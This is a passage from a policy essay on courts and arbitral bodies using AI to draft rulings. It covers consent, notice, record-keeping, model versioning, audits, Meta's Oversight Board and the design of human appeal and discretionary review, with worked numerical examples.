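By the association's own figures, the system resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. The association first attributed these figures to "early testing", before the system had opened. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association now calls the figures "early results", but does not give a number of cases on its product page.

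It also claims that cases take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would save 40–50% of the time, about twice the other figure. Under the rules, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, if everyone uses the full time, plus the time for comments on the summary. The 30-to-45-day figure presumably depends on the parties filing early or the count starting later.

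A court could copy the association's steps without relying on its savings. To judge the system, the court would need to know how many awards the arbitrators have signed and how often they changed the draft's result.

### Objecting before the ruling or appealing after it

Before an American trial, each side can demand documents and answers from the other, a process called discovery. Disputes about these demands can wait months for a judge. In *The agentic referee*, Schwartz (2026) reports a wait of more than four months in the California court department where she presided until recently.

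She suggests that both sides could agree to let an AI system propose a ruling. It would read the same papers as the judge and give a reasoned answer on each demand. Both sides would receive exactly what it produced, and either could object to any part. A judge would then decide the disputed parts afresh. If a motion covered 120 demands and the parties objected to nine of the answers, the judge would decide only those nine.

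Lawyers whose clients stand to lose will probably find mistakes that a busy arbitrator would miss, which is a good reason to show them the draft ruling. But they have little reason to report mistakes that harm only other people. For example, the draft might order a company to hand over an employee's medical notes. If she isn't a party and neither side objects, no judge considers her privacy. A court that adopted this design should therefore screen the draft for reserved questions even when nobody objects.

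Schwartz would leave the harshest penalties to judges, including orders that end a party's case or settle an issue against it. She would also exclude cases in which one side has no lawyer or is badly outmatched, because that side might not spot errors. That exclusion is sensible, but it would leave out the people Briggs expects to bring most of the new claims.

Her proposal also has a legal problem. Under California's court rules, courts must require their judges and staff to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI output. If a judge must check the whole draft before the parties see it, the court saves very little time. Schwartz argues that testing the system in advance, letting both sides examine the draft and having a judge decide any objections might together satisfy the "reasonable steps" requirement. The rules may change, because a law passed in 2026 directs the state's Judicial Council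 to revisit its guidance on AI (Mondaq, *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law*, 2026).

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests a pilot in which the parties to minor cases agree to an AI judge and can appeal to a human. He was about to contest a traffic ticket himself and would happily have taken an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

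| | AI arbitrator | Agentic referee | Lat's AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software produces | A draft award | A proposed ruling | A ruling |
| What the parties see before the ruling | Summaries | The full proposal | Nothing specified |
| When a human decides | Before every award | When a party objects | When a party appeals |
| Status | In use | Proposal | Proposal |

Lat's version would save the most judicial time. It suits traffic tickets because the court can refund a fine, but it would be much less suitable for orders that can't be undone.

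### Awards that a machine may have written

A machine can influence a ruling even if nobody has adopted any of these systems, because an arbitrator can use a chatbot in private. James LaPaglia, a consumer and small game developer, suspected his arbitrator of this after he lost a case against Valve, which runs the Steam games store. The award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, according to Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*.

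In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award. He argued that the arbitration agreement promised a human decision, and that courts had cancelled awards when arbitrators delegated their work to other people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces his evidence, which included uncited statements in the award that neither side had put forward. One was about horror elements in Roblox, which LaPaglia called a children's game with no such elements. His lawyer's clerk had also asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the writing suggested AI use.

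Valve replied that LaPaglia's only real evidence was the clerk's question to ChatGPT, which concerned one paragraph of a 27-page award. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own lawyer in the arbitration for submitting fake citations generated by AI. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the case because the amount in dispute didn't exceed the $75,000 threshold for federal jurisdiction. She never ruled on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered.

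ChatGPT's opinion was poor evidence, since chatbots can't reliably recognise machine-written text. The uncited statements were better evidence that something had gone wrong, though a person could have found them on the web. The parties had no chance to answer those statements, whatever their source. A log of the arbitrator's software use would have helped settle whether AI was involved, but LaPaglia had to argue from the style of the prose.

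American courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers. They generally can't review the reasoning behind the award. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn one. Parties who agree to binding arbitration therefore can't count on a court to correct a machine's mistakes.

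A ruling may be easier to challenge for improper delegation than for error. The Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had improperly delegated decision-making authority to AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). From January 2027, a California statute prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. It also prohibits them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment.

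Whether the AI arbitrator can operate under this law is unclear. Reed Smith (2026) concluded from a January draft that arbitrations in California could not use it. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) finds that the final version doesn't settle where assistance ends and delegation begins. The association's website describes the software as an analytical tool that makes no decisions on its own, but under the association's rules the parties consent to have the software make a "preliminary decision". A losing party could cite the rules to argue that the arbitrator delegated the decision. The association could answer that the parties, not the arbitrator, gave the software this task.

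### When consent is real

In August 2026 Vos told an audience in Sydney that people should keep their right to a human decision unless they have given "freely and fully informed consent" to a decision by a machine, according to Legal Futures' *Vos*. He saw no reason in principle to stop competent commercial parties from choosing something like the AI arbitrator. A builder and a developer who have lawyers can compare it with ordinary arbitration and turn it down.

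A consumer who clicks through a shop's terms is in a different position. If Maya's repair shop had a clause on page six of its terms sending all disputes to an automated tribunal, she would have accepted it to get her laptop mended. She couldn't have negotiated the clause, and she had no dispute to consider yet. The shop, though, might use the tribunal every month and know how it treats claims like hers.

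English law already protects Maya from much of this. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer if the claim is for £5,000 or less. In the United States, federal law generally enforces arbitration agreements as written. Amy Schmitz, another law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off. The question may soon matter to more people, because the association expects to extend its system to consumer and employment disputes.

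The association's current rules give a respondent ten business days after someone files a claim to accept or refuse the AI process. This is much better than getting consent through a clause in a sales contract, because the respondent already knows what the dispute is about. But Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree in advance. A tribunal for consumers should accept only consent given after the dispute has begun, and should charge nothing extra to have a human decide the case.

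Both sides also need the same information. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on the same reasoning the AI arbitrator uses. The roofer could run it first and agree to the AI process only if it predicted he would win, without the warehouse owner knowing. A tribunal that offers such a tool should tell both sides about it and require anyone who has used it to disclose the result before the other side agrees to the AI process.

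Even well-informed people may consent to an automated ruling only to avoid a long wait for a judge. Suppose a court finds that 90% of parties choose the machine when a judge would take two years, but only 40% do when a judge would take two months. About half of the parties would then be choosing the machine because of the delay. A court could measure this effect by offering a prompt human hearing to a random sample of parties.

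Parties should also be able to withdraw their consent, but only for a limited time. Under the association's rules both parties can leave together, but one can't leave alone unless the association decides that the case is unsuitable. This stops a debtor from quitting when he starts to lose, but it also stops a person from leaving when she sees from the summary that the software has misinterpreted her case. A fairer rule would let either side leave until the tribunal issues its draft. After that, the likely loser would nearly always leave if allowed to, so an objection or an appeal is the better remedy.

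Under the model clause, none of this matters for a flight claim, which the machine can decide whether or not the airline likes it.

### Notice and a chance to correct the facts

Parties need to know from the start that the tribunal is automated, even if they can't refuse to use it. The model clause requires every ruling to state who decided the case, but the ruling comes too late for the parties to act on that information. Someone who expects to meet a judge may save her explanation for a hearing that never happens. The notice should therefore tell her which steps the software performs, that it will use only what she uploads, and when a human will read the file.

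The tribunal should then show each party its account of the facts, because an error at this stage affects everything that follows. Asking people to approve a long summary isn't enough. The American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases. These parties may check every sentence and still not notice what is missing, so it would help to ask direct questions, such as "Is there a reason you were late that this summary leaves out?"

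The tribunal should also record how it handled each correction. If Maya adds that she was in hospital when the deadline passed, the ruling should state whether the tribunal accepted her account and whether that account affected the decision.

### Reasons that name the value choice

Reserved questions should already have gone to a judge, but smaller value choices remain in the open-standard cases the machine is allowed to decide. In another invented case, a kitchen fitter's contract requires him to finish in a "reasonable time". He stops work for 14 days after his mother dies, and the customer claims £400 for the delay.

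If the tribunal says only that the delay was unreasonable, a reviewer has almost nothing to assess. It would be more useful for the tribunal to write that the bereavement excused the first seven days, and that after this it gave more weight to the customer's need for a working kitchen. The fitter can then argue that seven days was too short, and an appeal judge can agree or disagree.

The stated reason may still not be what produced the result. A reviewer can test this much as Volokh would test for prejudice, by removing the bereavement from the case and running it again on the same version of the software. If the customer still gets the same amount, the bereavement probably made no difference, even if the ruling gives it as a reason. Since a model's answer can vary between runs, she should run the case several times with the bereavement and several times without it.

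### Storing the inputs and fixing the version

For its rulings to be reviewed, the tribunal has to store everything that affected the result: the parties' files, the text the software extracted from them, the software's instructions and settings, the legal sources it retrieved, and the exact version of the model. It should also keep each summary and draft, and any human edits, because reviewers could not tell from the final ruling alone whether the judge rewrote the reasoning or only corrected a date.

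The association's rules entitle parties to copies of the case documents on its platform, except those the association considers privileged or confidential. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness. Such rules protect arbitrators from being pursued by every losing party. But if the association treats the draft award as confidential, a party who suspects that the arbitrator signed it without reading it can't see the draft or question the arbitrator. A public tribunal should give the reviewing judge the full record, even if some of it stays hidden from the parties.

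The court must keep these records for as long as someone can challenge the ruling, which may be many years under the model clause. Suppliers may withdraw old models after a year or two, so the court's contract should require the supplier to keep each version available for retesting.

The tribunal should also use the same model version throughout a case. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge whose remarks Lat reports, warns of "model drift", in which a model built to reflect human values changes in ways its makers would find troubling. An ordinary update can change results too. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave nearly opposite advice on breaking a profitable contract, so replacing one with the other between the summary and the draft could change who wins.

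The association fixes the version of its rules when someone files a case, but those rules don't fix the version of the software, which has reached at least Release 1.6. If a tribunal discovers a serious fault partway through a case, it should tell both parties, start again with the corrected version, and let either of them withdraw any consent they gave. It shouldn't keep using the faulty version just to be consistent.

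### Orders that can't be undone

A right to review is worth little if the winner can act on the ruling before the review. The tribunal should automatically delay any action that a later judge couldn't reverse, such as an eviction, the demolition of a wall or the deletion of data. If the loser had to ask for a delay, people without lawyers would often miss the chance.

Delay also hurts winners who were right. If *p* is the chance that a reviewer will overturn the ruling, *H* the harm to the loser from enforcing a wrong ruling, and *D* the cost to the winner of waiting, the tribunal should suspend the ruling when:

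*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*

Suppose the automated tribunal orders an eviction for arrears, which it can decide because the rule leaves the court no choice. If 5% of such rulings are overturned, a wrongful eviction does £20,000 of harm, and a month's delay costs the landlord £900 when the ruling is correct, then the expected harm is £1,000 from enforcing the ruling at once and £855 from waiting. The tenant should therefore stay for the month. If the repair shop has to pay Maya £300, a mistake might cost it only £40 in trouble to get the money back. With the same 5% chance of error, the expected harm is £2, so even £10 of inconvenience to Maya from waiting justifies immediate payment. These figures are invented, and putting a price on losing a home is itself a value judgment, so the legislature should decide in advance which categories of ruling wait for review.

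### No precedent from machine rulings

A machine's ruling should bind only the parties to the case. If the same program decides 500 disputes about kitchen fitters the same way, the rulings can look like the settled view of 500 judges, although they all come from one choice. If the program then consults its earlier rulings, each repetition makes that choice look better supported.

Even if these rulings have no formal force as precedents, they can still influence later rulings if models are trained on them. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, from Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er warns that training on past construction awards could entrench old biases and suppress new legal arguments. Human arbitrators made those awards, and the concern is stronger for rulings made by a machine. A court should label its machine-made rulings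 and keep them out of both the training data and the legal sources that its software consults.

The tribunal should publish its rulings, with names removed, so that people can see how it treats cases like theirs and researchers can look for patterns. When a judge answers a question the tribunal has referred to her, her answer should carry whatever authority her court's decisions normally have, and the software should follow it.

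## Designing human review: appeal, discretionary review and audit

The kitchen fitter who stopped work after his mother's death could challenge the tribunal's ruling on two grounds. He might argue that he was away for 12 days, not 14, and that his messages to the customer prove it. He might also argue that seven days is too little time to allow anyone for a parent's death. A judge who accepts his account of the dates corrects an error that affects only him and his customer. If she agrees that seven days is too short, she helps settle what the law is, because the software should probably then treat other bereaved tradespeople differently too.

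Correcting errors takes many reviewers who can each handle many files, while settling the law takes a few reviewers with time to think and a way to make their answers binding. Vos wants humans to keep both jobs. He told an audience in Edinburgh in April 2026 that human judges will "surely still be needed" for final appeals about people's basic rights, and that humans will remain crucial to developing legal principles.

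### What each form of review does well

An appeal as of right is good at correcting errors that the loser can see. The fitter, for example, knows when he went back to work and has a reason to say so. Appeals are much worse at settling the law, because dozens of judges hear them and may give many different answers about bereavement. They also leave errors uncorrected when people don't appeal, such as a debtor who never opened the letter or a customer who doesn't know that the law entitled her to more.

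In discretionary review, a small body can pick one bereavement case out of hundreds, hear full argument and give a single answer. It is a poor way to correct errors. A fitter who is clearly right about his dates can't expect the body to choose his case, because the answer would matter to nobody else.

An audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining, so it can find mistakes that neither side noticed or that harm someone outside the case. If auditors choose the rulings at random, they can also estimate how often the tribunal goes wrong, which nobody can work out from appeals. But an audit only finds faults, so someone else needs the power to correct them.

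### How courts and agencies choose what to review

The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. The losing party petitions for certiorari, an order that brings the case up for review, and the Court takes the case if four of the nine justices agree to. In the term that began in October 2023, the Court received 4,223 filings and heard argument in 69 cases, or about 1.6%. Under its rules, the Court rarely takes a case just because a lower court misapplied a correctly stated legal rule. It looks mainly for important questions on which lower courts have given conflicting answers. When the Court declines a case, the lower court's ruling stands, but the Court has not endorsed it.

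The "rule of four" lets a minority of justices put a question on the Supreme Court's agenda even if the majority is content with the law as it stands. The rule is worth copying for contested value questions. The Court's main signal that a question needs review, disagreement among lower courts, is harder to copy because a single program will seldom conflict with itself. An automated tribunal would need to look for disagreement among humans, such as appeal judges.

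In England, most civil appeals need permission, though a few orders, such as one sending a person to prison for contempt, can be appealed without it. A first appeal must have a real prospect of success, or there must be some other compelling reason to hear it. A second appeal, to the Court of Appeal, must have a real prospect of success and also raise an important point of principle or practice, unless there is some other compelling reason to hear it. The UK Supreme Court takes only arguable points of law of general public importance and gives roughly 40 to 60 judgments a year. As a result, the lowest level of appeal mostly corrects errors, and the higher levels mostly settle law.

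The US Social Security Administration combines review on request with a process closer to an audit. A person who loses a claim for disability benefits before one of its judges has 60 days to ask its Appeals Council for review. The Council takes the case if the judge made a legal error, abused her discretion or ruled without substantial evidence, or if the case raises a broad question of policy. It can also take a case because of new evidence that would probably change the result. If the Council declines, the claimant can sue in a federal court.

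The Council can also review a decision on its own initiative within 60 days, selecting cases by random or selective sampling. In the 2011 financial year it examined 3,692 decisions wholly or partly in the claimant's favour and took action on about 22% of them. People rarely appeal against an award of benefits, so this figure, though old, shows how much an appeal system can miss.

The agency's rules forbid the Council from choosing its samples by judge or office. This protects judges from pressure to refuse more claims. Software has no independence to protect, so auditors of an automated tribunal should be free to concentrate on a particular version of the program.

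### Half a million appeals to Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest working example of a small group of people who can review rulings from a vast, largely automated system. The company, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Someone who has exhausted Meta's own appeals over a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can ask the Board to reverse the result. Meta can also refer cases. The Board may refuse ordinary referrals, but it must decide urgent ones within 30 days, according to Lawfare.

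Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members sets the selection criteria, such as a case's importance and its effect as a precedent, and picks cases by majority vote. A majority of the full Board can overrule the committee. A panel of five members decides each selected case.

The Oversight Board received 558,235 cases in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). That is about one decision for every 8,600 cases. The US Supreme Court hears a share of the cases brought to it that is about 140 times as large. Far more appeals go to Meta itself. In February 2024 alone, the company received more than 7 million from people whose posts it had removed under its rules on hateful conduct, according to the Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

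Thirty-one of the 65 were summary decisions, which the Board uses when Meta admits a mistake after the Board has asked about a case. Those users had already lost their appeals to Meta, yet Meta reversed its decisions when it looked again. Meta presumably made many similar mistakes in the cases that the Board didn't choose. The previous year, there were almost 400,000 appeals and 53 decisions. Discussing those figures, Social Media Today makes the best point in the Board's defence, that a change of policy after one case may resolve thousands of others.

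The Board's impact therefore depends on what happens after a ruling. Meta must follow its decision about a particular post unless doing so could break the law. Facebook (2020) promised to comply within seven days and to assess whether it could apply each ruling to "identical content with parallel context". When Facebook (2019) published the Board's charter, it explained that later panels should generally follow earlier decisions. But the Board can only recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems, and Meta can reject those recommendations as long as it replies publicly within 60 days.

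Compliance looks different depending on who counts and how. In its five-year review, the Board credits Meta with implementing 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Its annual report has a more detailed table, dated August 2025, that covers 315 of them:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
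| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

Anyone can verify full or partial implementation for only 107 of these, or 34%. Some of the rest may be genuine, but a court couldn't accept "we already do this" from its software supplier without checking.

### Who sits on the Board and who pays

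The Board has 21 members, whom Dawn describes as prominent figures including academics, media veterans and people from civil society. They serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years, and their terms renew automatically if they have fulfilled their contracts and want to stay. Meta helped choose the original members, but the Board now votes on new ones, and the managers of the company that runs it formally appoint them. Members can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, and removal requires a two-thirds vote and the approval of managers and trustees. These rules make it difficult to punish a member for an unwelcome decision.

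Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take back what it has already paid. In 2024 Meta added $30 million, enough to fund the Board through 2027, but it could decline to add more after that. A state that wanted a similar body for its automated tribunal should give it a budget that no single ministry can cut.

The Board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board could criticise the changes afterwards but could not stop them. It has also had to wait for power over matters that users care about a great deal. It did not agree to review how Meta disables accounts until late 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Its first decision on the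 subject raised concerns about due process, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

The Oversight Board sometimes has no case to decide when a problem is urgent. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a public statement about Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board (2026)). Such statements may embarrass Meta but are not binding.

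The comparison with courts is limited because Meta writes the rules that the Board applies. A user who loses can also post somewhere else, while a tenant who loses her case can't choose another legal system. Courts can therefore learn more from the Board about how case selection works at a huge scale than about how much power a reviewing body should have.

### A human for every complaint

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision about their content or account. A platform may automate that first decision completely, but Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the answers to complaints and bars the platform from deciding them "solely on the basis of automated means".

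A case that the Board decided in September 2026 shows the difference. Someone had manipulated a Muslim activist's television interview about menstrual health education to make her look ridiculous. The Board found that Meta had automatically closed both the report about the video and the appeal that followed, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). It ordered Meta to remove the video. Handling a complaint in the EU this way would be hard to reconcile with article 20(6), which applies whether or not the Board chooses to review a case.

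The article guarantees very little human attention, though. An employee who confirms the software's answer to hundreds of complaints a day might satisfy it. The Act partly makes up for this by letting users take a dispute to an independent body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and more than half of them were eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). People with a good case are more likely to complain, so this figure is not the error rate for all platform decisions.

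Suppose a tribunal makes 10,000 rulings and 200 of them are wrong. Half of the people wronged appeal, which makes 100 appeals. People who wanted a better result also appeal 1% of the 9,800 correct rulings, which adds 98. The appeal judges would then reverse 51% of the rulings they saw, even though the tribunal was right 98% of the time. Conversely, a bad tribunal may have very few reversals if the people it wronged are too ill or too poor to appeal.

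### What an audit of 300 rulings can find

A random audit avoids this problem, but its size limits what it can find. If a fault is present in a share *f* of rulings, the chance that an audit of *n* rulings includes at least one example is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of rulings contain a fault, a random audit of 300 rulings has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% contain it, the chance falls to 26%, and the court would need to audit about 3,000 rulings to raise it to 95%. In a tribunal that makes 10,000 rulings a year, a fault in 0.1% of them affects about ten people, who might be the ten whose cases involved a disability.

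Recognising a faulty ruling is also harder than including one in the sample. If auditors notice the 1% fault only half the time, their chance of finding it at all drops from 95% to 78%. If they check 300 rulings and find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean nearly 100 bad rulings a year.

A targeted audit can find bad rulings much more reliably when someone has an idea where to look. Suppose all ten bad rulings are among the year's 200 cases in which a party mentioned a bereavement. A random audit of 60 of those cases would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one bad ruling. The court could therefore draw part of its sample at random from all cases, to measure the overall error rate, and part from cases that involve illness, disability, bereavement or religion. It should report the two results separately, because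 combining them would distort the error rate.

On value questions, auditors may disagree about what counts as a fault. If three of five judges would have given the fitter longer than seven days, the audit has shown that the question divides judges, but not that the software made a mistake. It makes sense to send that question to the body that settles the law.

Some audits should happen before a ruling takes effect. If auditors discover six months later that the tribunal should have refused Maya's £300, she may have spent it, and she had no reason to expect a review. Sampling rulings in the first week and holding payment for a few days avoids most of these cases.

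### Who may ask for review, and which cases to take

People other than the losing party should be able to petition for discretionary review, because otherwise the reviewing body would hear nothing about rulings that suited both sides. In the earlier example, a draft order disclosed an employee's medical notes, and neither party cared. The employee should be able to petition, and so should someone acting for a child. A consumer organisation should have the same right, because it may notice a pattern across 500 small rulings that no single customer could see. Appeal judges and auditors should be able to refer cases, and the body should be able to take up a case on its own initiative, as the Appeals Council does.

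A petition should be a page long and free, or nearly free, to file. When Meta began letting people add context to their appeals, 80% of those who appealed against removals for hateful conduct in February 2024 added some. This suggests that people will explain themselves if a form has space for it, though it doesn't prove that the context changed the results.

The body then has to choose. The best reasons for taking a case would be that:

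- appeal judges have given different answers to the same value question;
- the answer would affect many rulings, or a few people very seriously;
- an audit has found a pattern that no party has challenged;
- public attitudes or the facts of life have changed since the body last decided.

Four of the review body's nine members should be enough to take a case. The body should also choose a few petitions by lot, because any list of criteria will reflect what its members already think is important. It should publish a one-line reason for each refusal, which would take little time and let people see whether it was avoiding, say, every case about disability.

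A large company might try to keep a question away from the reviewing body by settling with any customer whose petition succeeds. One possible answer comes from the Oversight Board, which still publishes a summary decision after Meta has reversed its own. A reviewing body could likewise let the parties settle the claim for money and still decide the question, as long as it appoints a lawyer to argue for any side that has stopped taking part.

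### Judges, lay members and legislators

Judges are the obvious members of the body because they know the surrounding law and are used to giving reasons. But they are a narrow group, and the panel of homeowning judges who agreed about tenants would agree again here. Lay members would bring other experience, and English employment tribunals have long had them sit alongside a judge in some cases. Any lay members need a full vote on the value question, because otherwise they are only consulted.

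The argument for legislators is that the body will choose between values for the whole country, which is what people elect them to do. But a legislator who votes on a named tenant's eviction has party managers and an election to think about. The ministry may also be the landlord. A body that includes serving politicians would have trouble qualifying as the independent tribunal that European human rights law requires. Britain's highest court sat in the House of Lords until 2009, but by long convention only the professional judges there decided appeals.

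Legislators can make the final decision without sitting on the body. Meta has 60 days to answer the Oversight Board's recommendations, and a parliament could set itself a similar deadline. If the body ruled that bereavement excuses 14 days of delay, a parliamentary committee would have to say publicly whether it accepted the ruling or would propose a different rule.

A body of five judges and four lay members, serving single, staggered nine-year terms, seems reasonable. An independent commission should choose them, so that neither ministers nor the software's supplier can. No mixture is perfect, and a 5 to 4 decision will still disappoint people who share the minority's values, but they will at least know who decided and be able to read the dissent.

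### Rehearing values and deferring on sums

Reviewers also need to know how much weight to give the machine's ruling. Appeal courts often defer to a trial judge because she saw the witnesses and they didn't. An automated tribunal that decides from documents lacks that advantage, since a reviewer can read everything it read. Any deference has to rest on how accurate the machine has proved at that kind of task, and on the time it saves.

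In the fitter's case, suppose the tribunal excused seven of the 14 days and awarded the customer £200 for the rest, at about £28.57 a day. The reviewer could treat the parts of that ruling differently:

1. For the multiplication, she accepts the tribunal's figure unless someone points to a mistake.
2. For the number of days he was away, she checks that the tribunal considered the messages and that its finding has evidence behind it. If it ignored them, she decides the point herself.
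3. For what the law means by a "reasonable time", she decides for herself, following any higher court.
4. For how much time a bereavement should excuse, she hears the question afresh and gives the machine's answer no weight.

American administrative law offers a model for checking the finding about the days. Caputo explains that courts without an agency's expertise can still take a "hard look" at whether it considered the whole record, and can insist on the true reasons for a decision instead of a justification made up later. But American courts have moved towards deciding for themselves what the law means. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

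English appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's discretionary decisions, which makes sense when the law has entrusted the choice to a particular person. They should not show the same restraint towards software, because its choice of values would then stand on every appeal unless it was outrageous, and no human would ever have made that choice.

Full rehearing makes the outcome depend again on the luck of which judge hears the appeal. One judge may allow the fitter ten days, while another may keep the seven. The reviewing body needs some of that disagreement to find the questions worth deciding, but the disagreement is hard on a fitter who gets the less generous judge.

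As in the gym case, the tribunal may word a value judgment as a finding of fact, so the reviewer must decide for herself which parts of a ruling involve values.

### What happens after a reversal

If the reviewing body decides that a parent's death normally excuses 14 days of delay, the fitter no longer owes the £200. The ruling should also bind the automated tribunal and the judges who hear appeals from it, or the next bereaved fitter would have to win the same argument again.

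A human judge can read the new ruling and follow it, but someone has to change the software. The simplest change is to add the ruling to the instructions and legal sources the model uses. If that doesn't work, the supplier may have to retrain the model. In either case the court should test the changed version on stored files before using it. If there were 150 earlier bereavement cases, the results should change in the ones where seven days made the difference. The court should also check that results stay the same in several hundred cases that have nothing to do with bereavement, because the changed model might wrongly excuse tradespeople who were late for other reasons but mentioned a relative.

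Meta has to apply a ruling to copies of a post only when doing so is technically and operationally feasible. A court shouldn't accept that condition. If the supplier can't make the software follow a ruling, every case of that type should go to a human judge until it can.

The Board's cases show why changing individual results isn't enough. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules, and software removes every new copy that matches. A reviewer once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. While such an image stays in the bank, the software can repeat the mistake thousands or even millions of times, and a successful appeal restores only that user's copy. After the Board's 2022 decision, Meta set up a team to manage the banks and a way to detect spikes in wrongly matched images. A tribunal should do something similar whenever several appeals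 succeed for the same reason, even if no reviewing body has taken up the question.

Past rulings are harder to deal with. Courts don't usually reopen a final judgment because a later case interpreted the law differently, partly because finding all the similar cases would take too long. An automated tribunal that has stored its inputs could find them in an afternoon. It could rerun the 150 bereavement cases and might find that 90 would now be decided differently, by an average of £200 each.

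Whether to reopen them should depend on why the body reversed the ruling. If the software had been misreading dates, the 90 people lost because of a defect in the court's own system, and they have a strong claim to correction. If the body made a new choice on a question that the law had left open, the old rulings were not exactly wrong when the tribunal made them, and people on the winning side have relied on them. It then seems fair to apply the new answer to pending cases and to rulings still within the time for appeal, and to leave the rest alone.

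When the fault was the court's, the state could pay the difference. In this example that would cost £18,000, and no customer would have to repay money she spent a year ago. Rehearing the 90 cases at four hours each would take 360 hours. But money can't correct an eviction or an order about a child, so people in those cases should get a letter explaining what went wrong and a prompt hearing before a judge.

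### The litigants whom nobody picks

The obvious objection to discretionary review is that it leaves nearly everyone without a human judge. If 10,000 people lose before an automated tribunal, 4% of them petition, and the reviewing body hears 20 cases, it refuses 380 of the 400 petitioners and reviews 0.2% of the rulings. Petitioners for certiorari are refused review even more often, but they have nearly always had a human judge already, and usually several, while the 380 refused here would have had none.

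If discretionary review were the only review, the objection would be decisive. Relying on it alone would also create a serious problem under European human rights law, which generally requires access to a court with full powers at some stage. Volokh's proposal for a human council that chooses which of the AI's rulings to review is open to this criticism, at least if a state applied it to trial courts as well as the highest courts.

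The objection is much weaker against a combined design, in which human judges decide reserved questions from the start and anyone who loses before the machine can appeal as of right. The reviewing body then only has to settle the law, and it can refuse a case without denying anyone their only chance of a human decision. The question is then whether the court can afford this design.

After the reserved cases, the panel tests and the one in twenty open-standard cases that go to judges at random, the illustrative court's machine decides 8,930 claims a year. The court had 8,900 hours of judges' time left before it paid for the random cases. With invented figures for everything else, the year might look like this:

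| Work | Cases | Judges' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Open-standard cases sent to judges at random, ten hours each | 120 | 1,200 |
| Appeals as of right by 10% of losing parties, four hours each | 893 | 3,572 |
| Petitions for discretionary review, half an hour each | 400 | 200 |
| Cases the body hears, five judges at 20 hours each | 20 | 2,000 |
| Audits, two hours each | 300 | 600 |
| **Total** | | **7,572** |

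This leaves 1,328 hours to spare, but the margin depends heavily on how many people appeal. The court could handle up to 1,225 appeals, or 13.7% of the machine's rulings. If a chatbot can write a claim in seconds, it can write an appeal as quickly, so Briggs's tsunami could arrive at the appeal stage instead. If people appealed 20% of the rulings, the court would need 11,144 hours, about 25% more than it has.

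A court in that position could shorten appeals that challenge only a calculation, since a judge can check one in minutes. It could also require permission for appeals about small debts, using the English test of a real prospect of success, as long as a judge reads each request. It should not let software decide which appeals go to a judge, because an appellant turned away by software would be no better off than one with no right to appeal.

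Even an affordable right of appeal doesn't help people who don't use it. Some will decide that £300 isn't worth another form, which is their choice. Others won't understand the ruling or won't believe that a person will read what they write. The tribunal can help by sending the appeal form with the ruling and naming the court where a judge will hear the case. The auditors can check whether these steps work by calling a random sample of losing parties who didn't appeal and asking them why.

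## Keeping human judgment from becoming a formality

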